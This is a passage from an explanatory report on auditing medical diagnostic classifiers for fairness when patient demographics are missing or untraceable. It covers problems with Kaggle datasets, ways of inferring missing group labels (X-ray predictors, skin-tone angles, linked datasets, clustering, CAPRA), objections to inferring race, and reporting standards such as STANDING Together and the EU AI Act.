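By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles that used the two datasets, according to QUT (2026). Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI, which together published 31 of the articles, have said they are investigating or will investigate. The Australian team has asked for both datasets to be removed, but the stroke table was still online, and researchers were still using it, when Retraction Watch reported on a different removal in July.

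Kaggle did remove one dataset, a folder of face photographs supposedly of people who had had a stroke. It included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that isn't caused by a stroke. Barnett had told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle left it up. He then traced four of the photographs to an article in a Canadian dental journal, and Kaggle took the folder down after the journal complained about copyright. The page now shows only an error message, so people who had already downloaded the photographs can't learn there what was wrong with the dataset.

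On 29 June, *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper that had used these face images. The retraction notice cited the images' unverifiable source and the lack of confirmed diagnoses and of information about ethical oversight.

### Other datasets with untraceable patients

Gibson and his colleagues chose two datasets because they were popular and poorly documented, so their study can't show how common the problem is. They plan to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes another case, a Kaggle collection of children's photographs that its creator had taken from websites related to autism. Nobody had verified the images or diagnoses, yet an estimated 90 or more published papers had used the collection by December 2025.

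Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (November 2026) reports on more than a dozen papers that trained AI models on fingerprint collections from Kaggle. Researchers in Australia traced the images to a single original dataset, which contains no information about blood type. The fingerprints may be real, but someone seems to have added false blood types later. Copying a dataset can therefore introduce false labels as well as lose real metadata, and an auditor needs the original to discover either problem.

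### Auditing a table of people who may not exist

A dataset of unknown origin can still list patients' sex and age. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses 1,000 records that include both, from a repository whose documentation doesn't establish whether the patients are real, partly simulated or entirely simulated. The paper acknowledges this and treats the records as a benchmark for methods. The table itself would still let someone else compare a classifier's errors for women and men.

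Suppose someone simulates a diabetes dataset by assigning each person's sex at random and using the same formula for everyone to decide who has diabetes. A classifier trained on this dataset correctly identifies 80% of 4,000 women with diabetes and 80% of 4,000 men with diabetes. The 95% confidence interval for the gap extends less than 2 percentage points either side of zero, so the audit can rule out a gap of 5 points. Few audits of real patients have enough data to do that.

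The calculation is correct, but the result follows from the formula the table's creator chose. With a formula that made diabetes harder to predict in women, the same audit would have found a gap. Neither result would help a doctor judge how well the classifier works for female patients, even if more rows made the estimate more precise.

Checks for duplicates and strange values can catch some simulated data, but they would miss a careful simulation. To establish that the patients exist, an auditor has to trace the records to a hospital, study or registry that can confirm it collected them.

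## Estimating or searching for groups that were not recorded

An auditor whose dataset lacks patients' race, sex or age can try to predict the missing labels from images, or use information from a second dataset that has them. The auditor can also have an algorithm search for groups of patients on whom the classifier often fails, without using named categories.

These methods can help when an attribute is absent or has missing values, but not when it is the same for everyone in the dataset. For example, every woman in the Pima file is Pima, so if a program predicted that 40 of them were not, all 40 predictions would be wrong.

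### Predicting sex, age and race from X-rays

Neural networks can recognise race in X-rays, so an auditor could use one to fill in missing labels. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (*FairLLaVA*, 2026) measured how well this works on X-rays from other hospitals. Their main project was training a chest X-ray report generator to rely less on traces of patients' age, sex and race. That training requires demographic labels, so they checked whether existing software could supply missing ones.

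The demographic predictors came from TorchXRayVision, a public set of chest X-ray models. They were trained on the CheXpert and NIH datasets, and the team ran them on two others.

| | MIMIC | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for sex | 0.955 | 0.984 |
| Average error in age | 7.0 years | 6.2 years |
| Share placed in the correct age group | 73% | 80% |
| AUC for race | 0.890 | Race not recorded |

Bhosale and colleagues conclude that software can predict missing attributes reliably. That is reasonable for sex but optimistic for the other attributes. Even with only three age groups (roughly under 45, 45 to 65, and over 65), the software put a quarter of the MIMIC images in the wrong group.

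The result for race, an AUC of 0.89, is also weaker than it looks. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with the same error rate for both would label about 81% of each group correctly, not 89%.

Prediction errors, like errors in hospital records, affect small groups most. Among 1,000 diseased patients, 100 of them in group B, the predictor would correctly label 81 of those 100 but also put about 174 of the other 900 in group B. Only about a third of the patients labelled B would belong there. If the classifier's true sensitivity were 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B, an audit using these labels would find a gap of about 6 points instead of 20.

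### How labelling errors change a measured gap

The effect is easier to follow with groups of equal size. Suppose each group has 100 diseased patients, with the same true sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.70, and a predictor gives 10% of each group the wrong label at random. Then

$$\text{sensitivity in labelled A} = \frac{90\times0.90+10\times0.70}{100}=0.88$$

$$\text{sensitivity in labelled B} = \frac{90\times0.70+10\times0.90}{100}=0.72$$

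When two groups are the same size and their labels are wrong at random at rate $e$, the measured gap between them is $(1-2e)$ times the true gap. With a 10% error rate, a true gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.16. An auditor who knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing 0.16 by 0.8.

That correction fails if the labelling errors are related to the classifier's errors. In every row below except the first, the predictor labels 90% of each group correctly.

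| Patients with the wrong label | Sensitivity in labelled A | Sensitivity in labelled B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Ten from each group at random | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Ten from A whom the classifier found, ten from B whom it missed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Ten from A whom it missed, ten from B whom it found | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ten from each group whom it missed | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

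In the third row, group A swaps ten of its 90 successes for ten of group B's failures. Group B already had 70 successes, so both groups now have 80 out of 100 and the gap disappears.

The fourth row, where the gap doubles, is quite plausible. Suppose the classifier works best on X-rays that look typical of group A. The predictor will tend to label group B patients as A when their X-rays look that way, and these are the patients the classifier finds. The last row could arise if both programs fail on blurred images.

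An auditor therefore can't tell from the accuracy of the labels how wrong the measured gap is. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) describes an example from Awasthi and colleagues, who built several models that inferred a sensitive attribute with 82% to 85% accuracy. The models made different mistakes, which affected how well the researchers could measure fairness.

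Inferred labels may still be accurate enough to help reduce a gap between groups, even if they can't be used to measure it precisely. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* tested six methods for making classifiers fairer on two standard fairness datasets and one from social media. When the inferred labels were reasonably accurate, the corrected classifiers were fairer than the best uncorrected one. These results don't show how well the methods would work on diagnostic classifiers.

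An auditor can check whether the group predictor's errors are related to the classifier's errors by using a sample of diseased patients whose true group is known. If the predictor mislabels patients the classifier missed more often than patients it detected, the simple correction won't work. Auditors can also hide some known labels and see whether their conclusion changes. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that this second test needs a baseline, because an audit's recommendation can also change through ordinary variation.

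### Estimating skin tone from photographs

With skin images, researchers often estimate skin tone directly instead of guessing race. A common measure is the individual typology angle, which *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) defines as

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}$$

Here $L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and $b^*$ measures how yellow or blue the colour is. A larger angle means lighter skin. *True to Tone?* (2026) lists the usual cut-offs for dividing the angle into six classes.

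| Class | Angle |
|---|---|
| I (lightest) | Above 55° |
| II | 41° to 55° |
| III | 28° to 41° |
| IV | 10° to 28° |
| V | −30° to 10° |
| VI (darkest) | Below −30° |

These classes resemble the six Fitzpatrick types, but the Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, which a photograph doesn't show.

The angle depends on the lighting as well as the skin. Skin with $L^*=65$ and $b^*=15$ has an angle of 45°, which is class II. If a shadow lowers $L^*$ to 55 and leaves $b^*$ unchanged, the angle falls to 18°, which is class IV. If the shadow lowers $L^*$ to 45, the angle falls to −18°, which is class V.

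In *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, Kalb and colleagues compared four ways of estimating skin colour from dermatoscopic images (close-ups taken with a special magnifier) and found large disagreements.

*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) uses a test that needs no skin-tone labels. It places each of 150 cut-out lesions on synthetic skin in six tones and checks whether the classifier changes its decision about melanoma. If it does, the surrounding skin is influencing the diagnosis. However, the test leaves the lesion itself unchanged, and disease can look different on dark skin, where redness, for example, often appears purple, brown or grey. A classifier could therefore pass the test and still miss melanomas in dark-skinned patients.

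### Filling in labels for a million skin images

In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) inferred missing labels on a much larger scale. They combined 29 public datasets containing 1,135,082 distinct images. They used neural networks to convert each image to a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar lists. They then trained simple models on the labelled images to predict skin type, age, sex and geographic origin for the unlabelled ones.

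An estimated 5.8% of the images show Fitzpatrick types V and VI, compared with 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. Children account for 3.0% of the images but 31.2% of patients.

The estimate for skin type depends almost entirely on inference. Inferring the missing labels raised the share of images with a skin type by 97.1 percentage points, so fewer than 3% had one originally. If the model wrongly put 2% of the lighter-skinned images in types V and VI, those mistakes would make up about a third of the 5.8% assigned to those types.

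Gröger and colleagues tested the predictions on two datasets held out of training. They also asked five dermatologists to label 150 cases, and the dermatologists agreed with the model more than with each other. This is encouraging, though it may partly reflect how hard the task is for dermatologists. The team also argues that the inferred labels have a similar distribution to the recorded ones, but this is weaker evidence, because a model trained on the recorded labels would tend to reproduce their distribution even if it made many mistakes.

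Public datasets probably do contain few images of dark skin, since the gap is so large and other reviews have found the same. Comparing a classifier's sensitivity between skin types is harder, because the result depends on which images have the wrong skin-type label.

The same method can give clues about where data came from when its origin is unknown. Gröger and colleagues found that some supposedly separate datasets, such as Fitzpatrick17k and SkinCAP, overlap heavily, so training on one and testing on the other isn't external validation.

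### Borrowing labels from a second dataset

US health insurers don't know the race of most of their members. Many researchers estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on the racial make-up of each surname and each neighbourhood to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. In an illustration by Kallus and colleagues, someone named Jones in a particular postcode has a 47% chance of being White. An auditor who labels everyone named Jones there as White would mislabel more than half of them.

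Two studies of mortgage data found that inferring race from names and addresses tended to exaggerate the true disparity. The method is also less accurate for people who change their surname after marrying someone of another race. Outsiders can't use it on most public medical datasets, because hospitals remove names and addresses before publishing the data.

Kallus and colleagues treat unrecorded groups as a general problem of combining two datasets. One dataset has the diagnoses and the classifier's results, while the group is recorded only in the other. The two share some variables, such as postcode or a genetic variant, but nothing that identifies the same person in each.

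An auditor can then proceed as follows:

1. Divide the patients by the shared variable.
2. Use the second dataset to estimate each group's share of every division.
3. Within each division, work out the fewest and the most of the group's patients that the classifier could have missed.
4. Add up the results to get limits on the gap.

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 diseased patients, half of whom carry a genetic variant. It misses the disease in 100 carriers and 20 non-carriers. In a second dataset of similar patients, 95% of carriers belong to group B and 95% of non-carriers belong to group A.

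The classifier missed 120 patients, 100 of whom are carriers. Only 25 carriers belong to group A, so between 75 and 120 of the missed patients belong to group B. Each group has 500 patients, so the auditor can conclude, without knowing any patient's group, that sensitivity is between 6 and 24 percentage points lower in group B than in group A.

The limits quickly become less useful when the variant predicts group membership less accurately. In the table, a positive gap means lower sensitivity in group B.

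| Share of carriers in group B, and of non-carriers in group A | Limits on the gap | Single estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 to 24 points | 14 points |
| 90% | −4 to 24 points | 13 points |
| 70% | −24 to 24 points | 6 points |

The single estimate in the last column needs a much stronger assumption, called conditional independence. Among carriers, the classifier must miss the same share of both groups, and likewise among non-carriers. In the first row, group B would then include 95% of the 100 missed carriers and 5% of the 20 missed non-carriers. That is 96 missed patients, compared with 24 in group A, and a gap of 14 points between the groups' miss rates.

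This assumption presupposes much of the answer, because it attributes the whole gap to the variant and rules out any other difference between the groups. Kallus and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases, since two datasets rarely share enough variables to explain everything.

The limits require a weaker assumption, that the shared variable has the same relationship to group membership in both datasets, but an auditor can't defend even that for patients of unknown origin. If the second dataset covers all patients, not just those with the disease, the auditor also has to allow for the disease being more common in one group, which makes the limits even wider.

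Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. They tested a program that recommended a high or low dose, and measured how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. They hid race in half the records and used the other half as the second dataset.

With genetic variants as the shared variables, the limits showed that the program did worse for Asian patients than for the others. With current medications added, the limits also showed that it did better for Black patients than for everyone else combined. They never showed whether it did better for Black patients or for White patients.

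The method was less informative for mortgage approvals, where the shared variables were county and income. The limits contained the true difference between racial groups but were so wide that they included zero.

### Searching for patients on whom a classifier fails

An auditor can also look for failures without choosing groups in advance, most directly by collecting the classifier's mistakes and checking what the patients have in common. Some training methods similarly treat patients with large errors as the disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues warn that such a group may consist mainly of misclassified cases and outliers instead of a disadvantaged community. The approach can also become circular, since the classifier's sensitivity is zero in any group made up only of patients whose disease it missed.

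Clustering algorithms reduce this risk by grouping similar patients, whether or not the classifier was right about them. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested this on 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with more metadata. Their classifier looked for an enlarged heart. They found groups in four steps:

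1. They converted each image to a list of numbers using CLIP, a general model trained on ordinary pictures and their captions.
2. They combined these numbers with the classifier's score for the image.
3. On one set of images, an algorithm divided the results into 15 clusters of similar cases.
4. They assigned new images to the clusters and measured the classifier's errors in each.

The first three steps don't require any diagnoses or demographic labels, but measuring errors does require diagnoses.

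| | 15 clusters | 17 groups from the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Groups with a significant difference in sensitivity | 7 | 6 |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that clustering reveals larger gaps than ordinary subgroup analysis, but part of this result comes from the method. The algorithm used the classifier's scores to form the clusters, so it put many high-scoring images together. In one such cluster, the classifier flagged almost everyone, giving a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. Any group of high-scoring images would show high sensitivity and low specificity. This cluster was also the only one with a significant difference in AUC, possibly because patients with similar scores are hard to rank.

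The clusters mostly reflected how staff had taken the X-ray, whether it showed tubes or other devices, and how high the classifier's score was. The classifier performed poorly on one cluster that contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier to do better on that cluster, which raised the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on X-rays with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. That test used only 200 images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

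Some differences remained unexplained, including a 24-point gap in sensitivity between two clusters with similar metadata. The results also depended on the image model. When the team replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, four clusters were associated with lung disease and one with older patients.

### Why a cluster may not match a protected group

Race had little influence on the clusters, and Pacific Islander was the only racial or ethnic category clearly linked to any of them. But when patients were grouped by recorded race, sensitivity differed substantially, at 0.60 for Black patients and 0.43 for White patients. An auditor who relied on the clusters alone would probably have missed this difference.

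Clustering can miss a disparity between racial groups because the algorithm groups images that look alike, and patients of the same race can have very different X-rays. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and every cluster contains equal numbers of diseased patients from each. Sensitivity will then be 0.80 in every cluster, and the search will not find the difference. A cluster can also reveal a real failure that is unrelated to race, sex or age, such as the one involving pacemakers.

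Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on images to which they had added a fake hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or both. The clusters separated all the combinations. This shows that the method can find conspicuous features that strongly affect the classifier, but it is little evidence of whether the method can find subtler ones.

### How CAPRA works

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Calibrated Proxy-Axis Risk Auditing (CAPRA), which combines inferred labels with a search for failures. It is designed for hospitals that use a classifier on images without metadata. An "axis" is an attribute such as age, sex or image quality, and a "proxy" is an estimate of that attribute from the image.

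CAPRA requires a small set of images with real metadata, on which it checks its estimates. It works in these steps:

1. For each attribute, a separate model predicts the patient's value from the image, for example "aged 55 to 64".
2. CAPRA trains a diagnostic classifier on the images together with these predictions.
3. It uses the images with real metadata to correct the predicted probabilities.
4. It gives each prediction a reliability score, and gives more weight to attributes that it can predict well and that are linked to large differences in error.
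5. An auditor compares errors between the estimated groups, ignoring very small ones. As an option, CAPRA can retrain the last parts of the classifier with extra weight on patients from groups with high error rates.

The correction in step 3 is

$$q=(1-\lambda)\,\text{softmax}(s/\tau)+\lambda C$$

The softmax function turns the model's raw scores $s$ into probabilities, and $\tau$ makes them more or less extreme. $C$ is the fraction of labelled patients with the same prediction who actually had each value, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight $C$ gets. Suppose the model gives a 96% probability that a patient is a woman, but only 80% of the labelled patients it predicted to be women were women. With $\lambda=0.5$, the corrected probability is 88%. CAPRA corrects each patient's probability using only other patients' labels.

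The reliability score is

$$r=1-\frac{H(q)}{\log n}$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the corrected probabilities and $n$ is the number of possible values. The score is 1 for a certain prediction and 0 if every value is equally likely. A probability of 88% for one of two sexes scores 0.47.

### How well CAPRA found the groups

Li and colleagues used four public datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Diagnosis | Attributes audited |
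|---|---|---|---|
| BRSET | Brazilian photographs of the retina | Three grades of diabetic eye disease | Age, sex, camera and several measures of image quality |
| mBRSET | Retinal photographs from a handheld camera | The same three grades | None; used only for external validation |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | Seven types of lesion | Age, sex and location on the body |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Age, sex and the view of the chest |

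They compared CAPRA's groups with those from two other methods, one that clustered the images themselves and another, ExMap, that clustered heatmaps showing which parts of each image influenced the classifier. In the next table, agreement is the share of images that a method placed in the correct group for the attribute most closely linked to failure. The gap is the difference in performance between the groups, in percentage points.

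| | BRSET | HAM10000 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real metadata | Gap 4.9 | Gap 33.4 | Gap 6.3 |
| CAPRA | Agreement 83.3%, gap 19.0 | Agreement 81.7%, gap 10.8 | Agreement 70.5%, gap 22.5 |
| Image clustering | Agreement 37.6%, gap 38.6 | Agreement 29.1%, gap 51.0 | Agreement 72.2%, gap 81.3 |
| ExMap | Agreement 37.4%, gap 36.3 | Agreement 27.8%, gap 51.4 | Agreement 84.2%, gap 63.1 |

CAPRA's groups matched the real ones far better than the other methods' groups did on BRSET and HAM10000, but not on CheXpert. An audit needs a gap close to the real one, whereas Li and colleagues count a smaller gap as better. CAPRA did poorly by the audit's standard, because its gap was nearly four times the real one on BRSET and CheXpert and only a third of it on HAM10000, where the two cruder methods came closer. CAPRA overstated one gap and understated another even with more than 80% of its labels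 correct.

CAPRA was more useful for improving classifiers. The team combined it with each of five existing methods meant to raise accuracy in the worst-performing group, and tested each combination on three datasets. Worst-group accuracy improved in 14 of the 15 cases, and overall balanced accuracy in 11. The best combination raised worst-group accuracy from 66.9% to 79.0% on BRSET and from 39.1% to 49.4% on HAM10000. On CheXpert, the strongest existing method did better without CAPRA (77.7% compared with 74.5%).

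On the handheld photographs, the full version of CAPRA had a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, compared with 66.8% for a simpler version, but the ranges Li and colleagues report for these figures overlap. On BRSET itself, the simpler version scored slightly higher.

CAPRA needs relatively little metadata. On BRSET, most of the improvement came from increasing the labelled share from 2% to 5%. But if a dataset omits an attribute entirely, an auditor would have to get some labels from the original hospital or from similar patients elsewhere. Li and colleagues didn't include race among the attributes, so their results don't show how well CAPRA would audit for it. They caution that its estimates are not real metadata and that doctors should not use them to make decisions about patients.

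### Objections to inferring race

Many people object to having software guess a patient's race. Race is a social category, and a program that predicts it from an X-ray or a surname may assign patients an identity they would reject. Some patients have declined to state their race, and a prediction overrides that choice. It can also create a sensitive record where none existed. Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring something else. *Gender Shades*, a study of facial analysis software cited by Wang and colleagues, used skin type partly because racial categories change over time and between places.

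One reply is that an audit needs only totals and doesn't have to keep anyone's label. If $q_i$ is the estimated probability that patient $i$ belongs to group B, then

$$\text{estimated sensitivity in B}=\frac{\text{sum of } q_i \text{ for diseased patients the classifier found}}{\text{sum of } q_i \text{ for all diseased patients}}$$

A hospital could calculate $q_i$ for each patient, add it to the two sums and delete it immediately. Only the sums would leave the hospital. If several organisations hold different parts of the data, they can use multiparty computation to calculate totals without showing each other their records. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* notes that this is hard in practice because all the organisations have to be online at the same time.

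This addresses the worry about stored records well, as long as the hospital doesn't publish totals for groups so small that they identify someone. It doesn't help patients who object to the prediction itself, or make the estimate more reliable. The formula gives the right answer only if the probabilities are accurate and the classifier does equally well in both groups among patients with the same probability. Asking patients how they identify avoids the guesswork and lets them decline, but it is rarely possible for a dataset that is already public.

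### Which methods would work on the Wisconsin data

The cell measurements in the Wisconsin Diagnostic file are enough for clustering but not for most of the other methods.

| Method | Could an auditor use it on the Wisconsin file? |
|---|---|
| Predicting age, sex or race | Only with cells from other patients, measured in the same way and with these attributes recorded |
| Surname and address | No, because the file has neither |
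| Skin tone from photographs | No, because the file has no pictures of skin |
| Combining with a second dataset | Only to estimate a group's share of the cancers |
| Clustering | Yes |
| CAPRA | No, because it needs images and some real metadata |

A predictor might fail even with labelled cells from other patients, because the shape of a cell nucleus may reveal little about a woman's age or race.

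An auditor could use a cancer registry to estimate roughly what share of breast cancer patients in the area belonged to a group. If the share was 5%, about 11 of the file's 212 malignant cases would come from that group. A classifier that missed 11 of the 212 could have missed all of the group's cases or none of them, so the registry would be of little help.

An auditor could run a clustering algorithm on the 30 measurements and compare errors between clusters. With 15 clusters, as in the chest X-ray study, each would average about 14 malignant cases. If the classifier found 13 of 14, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 0.69 to 0.99. Fewer clusters would give more precise results. The auditor could warn doctors about any type of cell that the classifier often misses, but still couldn't link the failure to patients' age or race.

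## Reporting standards, legal duties and reasons to withhold data

Guessing the demographics of patients in an old dataset is a poor substitute for having recorded them. Usually only the people who collect the data can record this information, so most proposals for reform specify what they should publish. Nearly all of these proposals are voluntary. The main legal duty, in the European Union's AI Act, won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and a pending reform could remove it before then.

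Publishing details that help auditors can also make patients easier to identify, and some communities don't want outsiders to hold their data at all. Auditors can sometimes assess a classifier's fairness without seeing the data.

### How experts chose the STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together is an international project on the diversity of the data behind health AI. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations, 18 for dataset creators and 11 for dataset users.

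Arora, Alderman and colleagues (2023) first looked for existing standards. Their search, reported in *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, covered more than 10,000 records and found 30 that were relevant, only four of them by international teams from several disciplines. The experts they surveyed generally wanted guidelines but disagreed about how to put them into practice.

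The project then ran a Delphi study, in which participants vote on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording in between. The first online round had 194 participants, the second had 106, and the third, which covered a single late proposal, had 71. The organisers would have dropped any item that at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude, but none reached that level. In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham, England, and voted again, keeping an item only if at least 70% wanted to include it. They removed three items and added one.

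The online rounds were a weak filter, since an item could survive them with 70% of voters against it, and all the cuts came at the meeting. The project's headline figure of 58 countries also overstates its reach, because it includes countries where people had only opened the drafts on its website. The Delphi participants came from 25 countries. The process shows that a varied group found the recommendations reasonable, but it didn't test whether following them leads to better audits.

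### What dataset makers and users should report

The recommendations cover each way in which information goes missing.

| Gap | What the maker should document | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Absent attribute | Which relevant attributes are missing, and why | Explain why results for those groups are unavailable |
| Constant attribute | Which expected groups are missing, and why | State which intended patients the data leave out, and plan for the consequences |
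| Missing values | The share of blanks, their causes and any differences between groups | Check whether the gaps affect some groups more than others |
| Merged or estimated categories | Who chose the categories and how, with the original values where possible | Report how the classifier's development used them |
| Unknown origin | The setting, place and period, any source datasets, and whether any data are synthetic | State which documentation is missing, and why |

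Makers should also describe what patients were told about the use of their data and whether they consented. Where possible, patients should report their own race, gender and similar attributes. If software estimated an attribute, makers should disclose this in the documentation so that auditors know a column headed "race" contains guesses.

STANDING Together recommends that dataset users decide in advance which groups might be at risk, then report the classifier's performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty. They should also look for problems in groups they didn't anticipate. Users who set different decision thresholds for different groups should explain why, although STANDING Together doesn't endorse such methods.

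The recommendations don't set a fixed list of attributes. The project first focused on race and ethnicity but widened its scope because the characteristics that affect health differ between countries. In some places, caste or tribe matters more than race. This flexibility makes the recommendations usable in many countries, but it also lets a dataset's creator decide that an inconvenient attribute isn't relevant.

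Alderman and colleagues don't intend the recommendations as a pass-or-fail checklist. They ask anyone who can't follow one to explain why, and they regard an honest account of a dataset's limits as a strength. A hospital could therefore follow all 18 documentation recommendations and still publish no demographic columns. This would be better than giving no explanation, because an auditor would learn why the columns were missing and whom to ask, but the auditor still couldn't calculate sensitivity separately for women and men.

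The recommendations also depend on the dataset's maker knowing the required information and reporting it honestly. The uploader of the Kaggle diabetes table declined to name the healthcare providers, which the recommendations would have required.

### "Unknown" and "prefer not to say"

Many datasets simply record race as missing for every patient without a usable label. STANDING Together instead asks dataset makers to report the share of entries marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and to explain the reasons if they can. Users should then check whether the dataset's limitations differ for these patients.

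It helps to record "unknown", "prefer not to say" and "other" as separate values. "Unknown" often means that nobody asked, "prefer not to say" means that the patient was asked and declined, and "other" may be a clear answer for which the form had no box. An auditor who sees only a blank can't tell whether the patient declined or was never asked, and so has less basis for judging whether the labels are missing at random.

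An auditor can also calculate errors for these patients as groups in their own right. Suppose a dataset includes 850 patients with the disease.

| Entry for race | Diseased patients found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded race | 540 of 600 | 0.90 |
| Unknown | 172 of 200 | 0.86 |
| Prefer not to say | 35 of 50 | 0.70 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from 0.56 to 0.81, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The auditor can't tell which racial groups these 50 patients belong to, but can report that the classifier works worse for people who declined to answer. Dropping them from the audit would have hidden the problem. Reporting them as a separate group also respects their choice, because it doesn't assign them a race.

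### An entry for the Wisconsin Diagnostic file

The table below applies the main documentation recommendations to the Wisconsin Diagnostic file. "Blank" means that the file's public description doesn't give an answer.

| Recommendation | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary (1.1a) | 569 cases, 212 of them malignant, each with 30 measurements of cell nuclei from a breast lump |
| Identity and access (1.1b) | Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic), UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1995, with a named licence |
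| Data origin (1.1d) | University of Wisconsin Hospitals, Madison; what patients were told: blank |
| Sampling (1.1e) | How Wolberg selected the cases: blank |
| Changes over time (1.1f) | Blank; the known batch dates belong to the Original file |
| Groups in the dataset (1.2a) | Blank |
| Patients' attributes (1.2b and 1.2c) | No age, sex or race; reason: blank |
| Changes to the data (1.3b) | A program calculated the measurements from images of cells |
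| Missing data (1.3c) | No empty cells, but age, sex and race are missing for all 569 cases |
| Diagnostic labels (1.3f) | Benign or malignant; how doctors confirmed the diagnosis: blank |
| Ethics and governance (1.4a) | Consent, data protection and ethical review: blank |
| Bias assessments (1.4c) | A FanFAIR score of 70%, which took no account of who the patients were |

The repository lists the file as having no missing values, but STANDING Together defines missing data as information that is absent "where it would be expected to be present". By that definition, each patient's age would count as missing.

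Anyone familiar with the file could write such an entry to warn students and researchers not to draw conclusions about groups of patients. Only someone with access to the hospital's records from around 1990, if they still exist, could add the missing information.

### Checklists for studies and image collections

Other standards apply to research papers rather than datasets. TRIPOD+AI covers studies of prediction models and has 27 main items, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. Authors should state the source of their data, such as a registry or routine care, when patients entered the study, the number and location of the centres, and who was eligible. They should report these details separately for the data used to build the model and the data used to test it.

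A researcher who downloads a table with no traceable source can't answer these questions, and a careful reviewer would treat the missing answers as a warning. Journals still published the studies built on the Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables, even though those studies left most of the questions unanswered.

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updated a similar checklist for imaging studies. The checklist covers the source of the data, any use of public datasets and the number of patients. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, a review of cervical cell image datasets, found that nearly all gave the number of images but only 46.4% gave the number of patients.

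The radiologists' 2025 roadmap on measuring bias is more specific about equipment, thresholds and demographic categories, but it is voluntary expert advice.

In October 2026, the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published TRAM-AI, a checklist for public imaging datasets. Yesil (2026), in *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable*, reports that a panel of 33 experts began with 16 items and kept 14 that at least 75% of the panel rated both critical and feasible. The checklist's developers then tried it on ten public datasets.

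| Item | Datasets that met it |
|---|---|
| Trusted repository | 9 of 10 |
| De-identification | 9 of 10 |
| Records linked to individual patients | 9 of 10 |
| Standard labels for training and test sets | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic check for damaged files | 1 of 10 |

Nine of the ten datasets linked records to individual patients, a much better result than for the cervical images, but ten datasets are too few to represent public imaging data. Yesil's headline is also too strong. A developer can still use a dataset that lacks standard training and test sets, though other teams may then divide the patients differently and get results that aren't comparable. Yesil's items concern whether engineers can use the files, so a dataset could meet all five in the table without recording anyone's age, sex or race.

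All these checklists describe a dataset at one moment, but users go on finding problems for years. A living review of medical imaging datasets, which its maintainers continue to update, was presented at a conference in Athens in June 2025. Its database shows which later research cites each dataset, including work that documents it. Someone about to download a dataset could then learn of a shortcut that another team had already found in the data, even if the original page never mentioned it.

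### Which rules are binding

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together, TRIPOD+AI, CLAIM and TRAM-AI | Guidance, unless a journal, funder or regulator requires it | Dataset makers and researchers |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 (data quality) | Law, but the duties haven't started | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a (sensitive data) | In force; permits bias checks under strict conditions | Suppliers and users of AI systems |
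| GDPR in the EU, HIPAA in the US | Binding | Organisations that hold patients' data |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Recommendations | Device manufacturers |

None of these rules generally obliges someone who publishes a medical dataset to include patients' race, sex or age.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside body's approval before sale.

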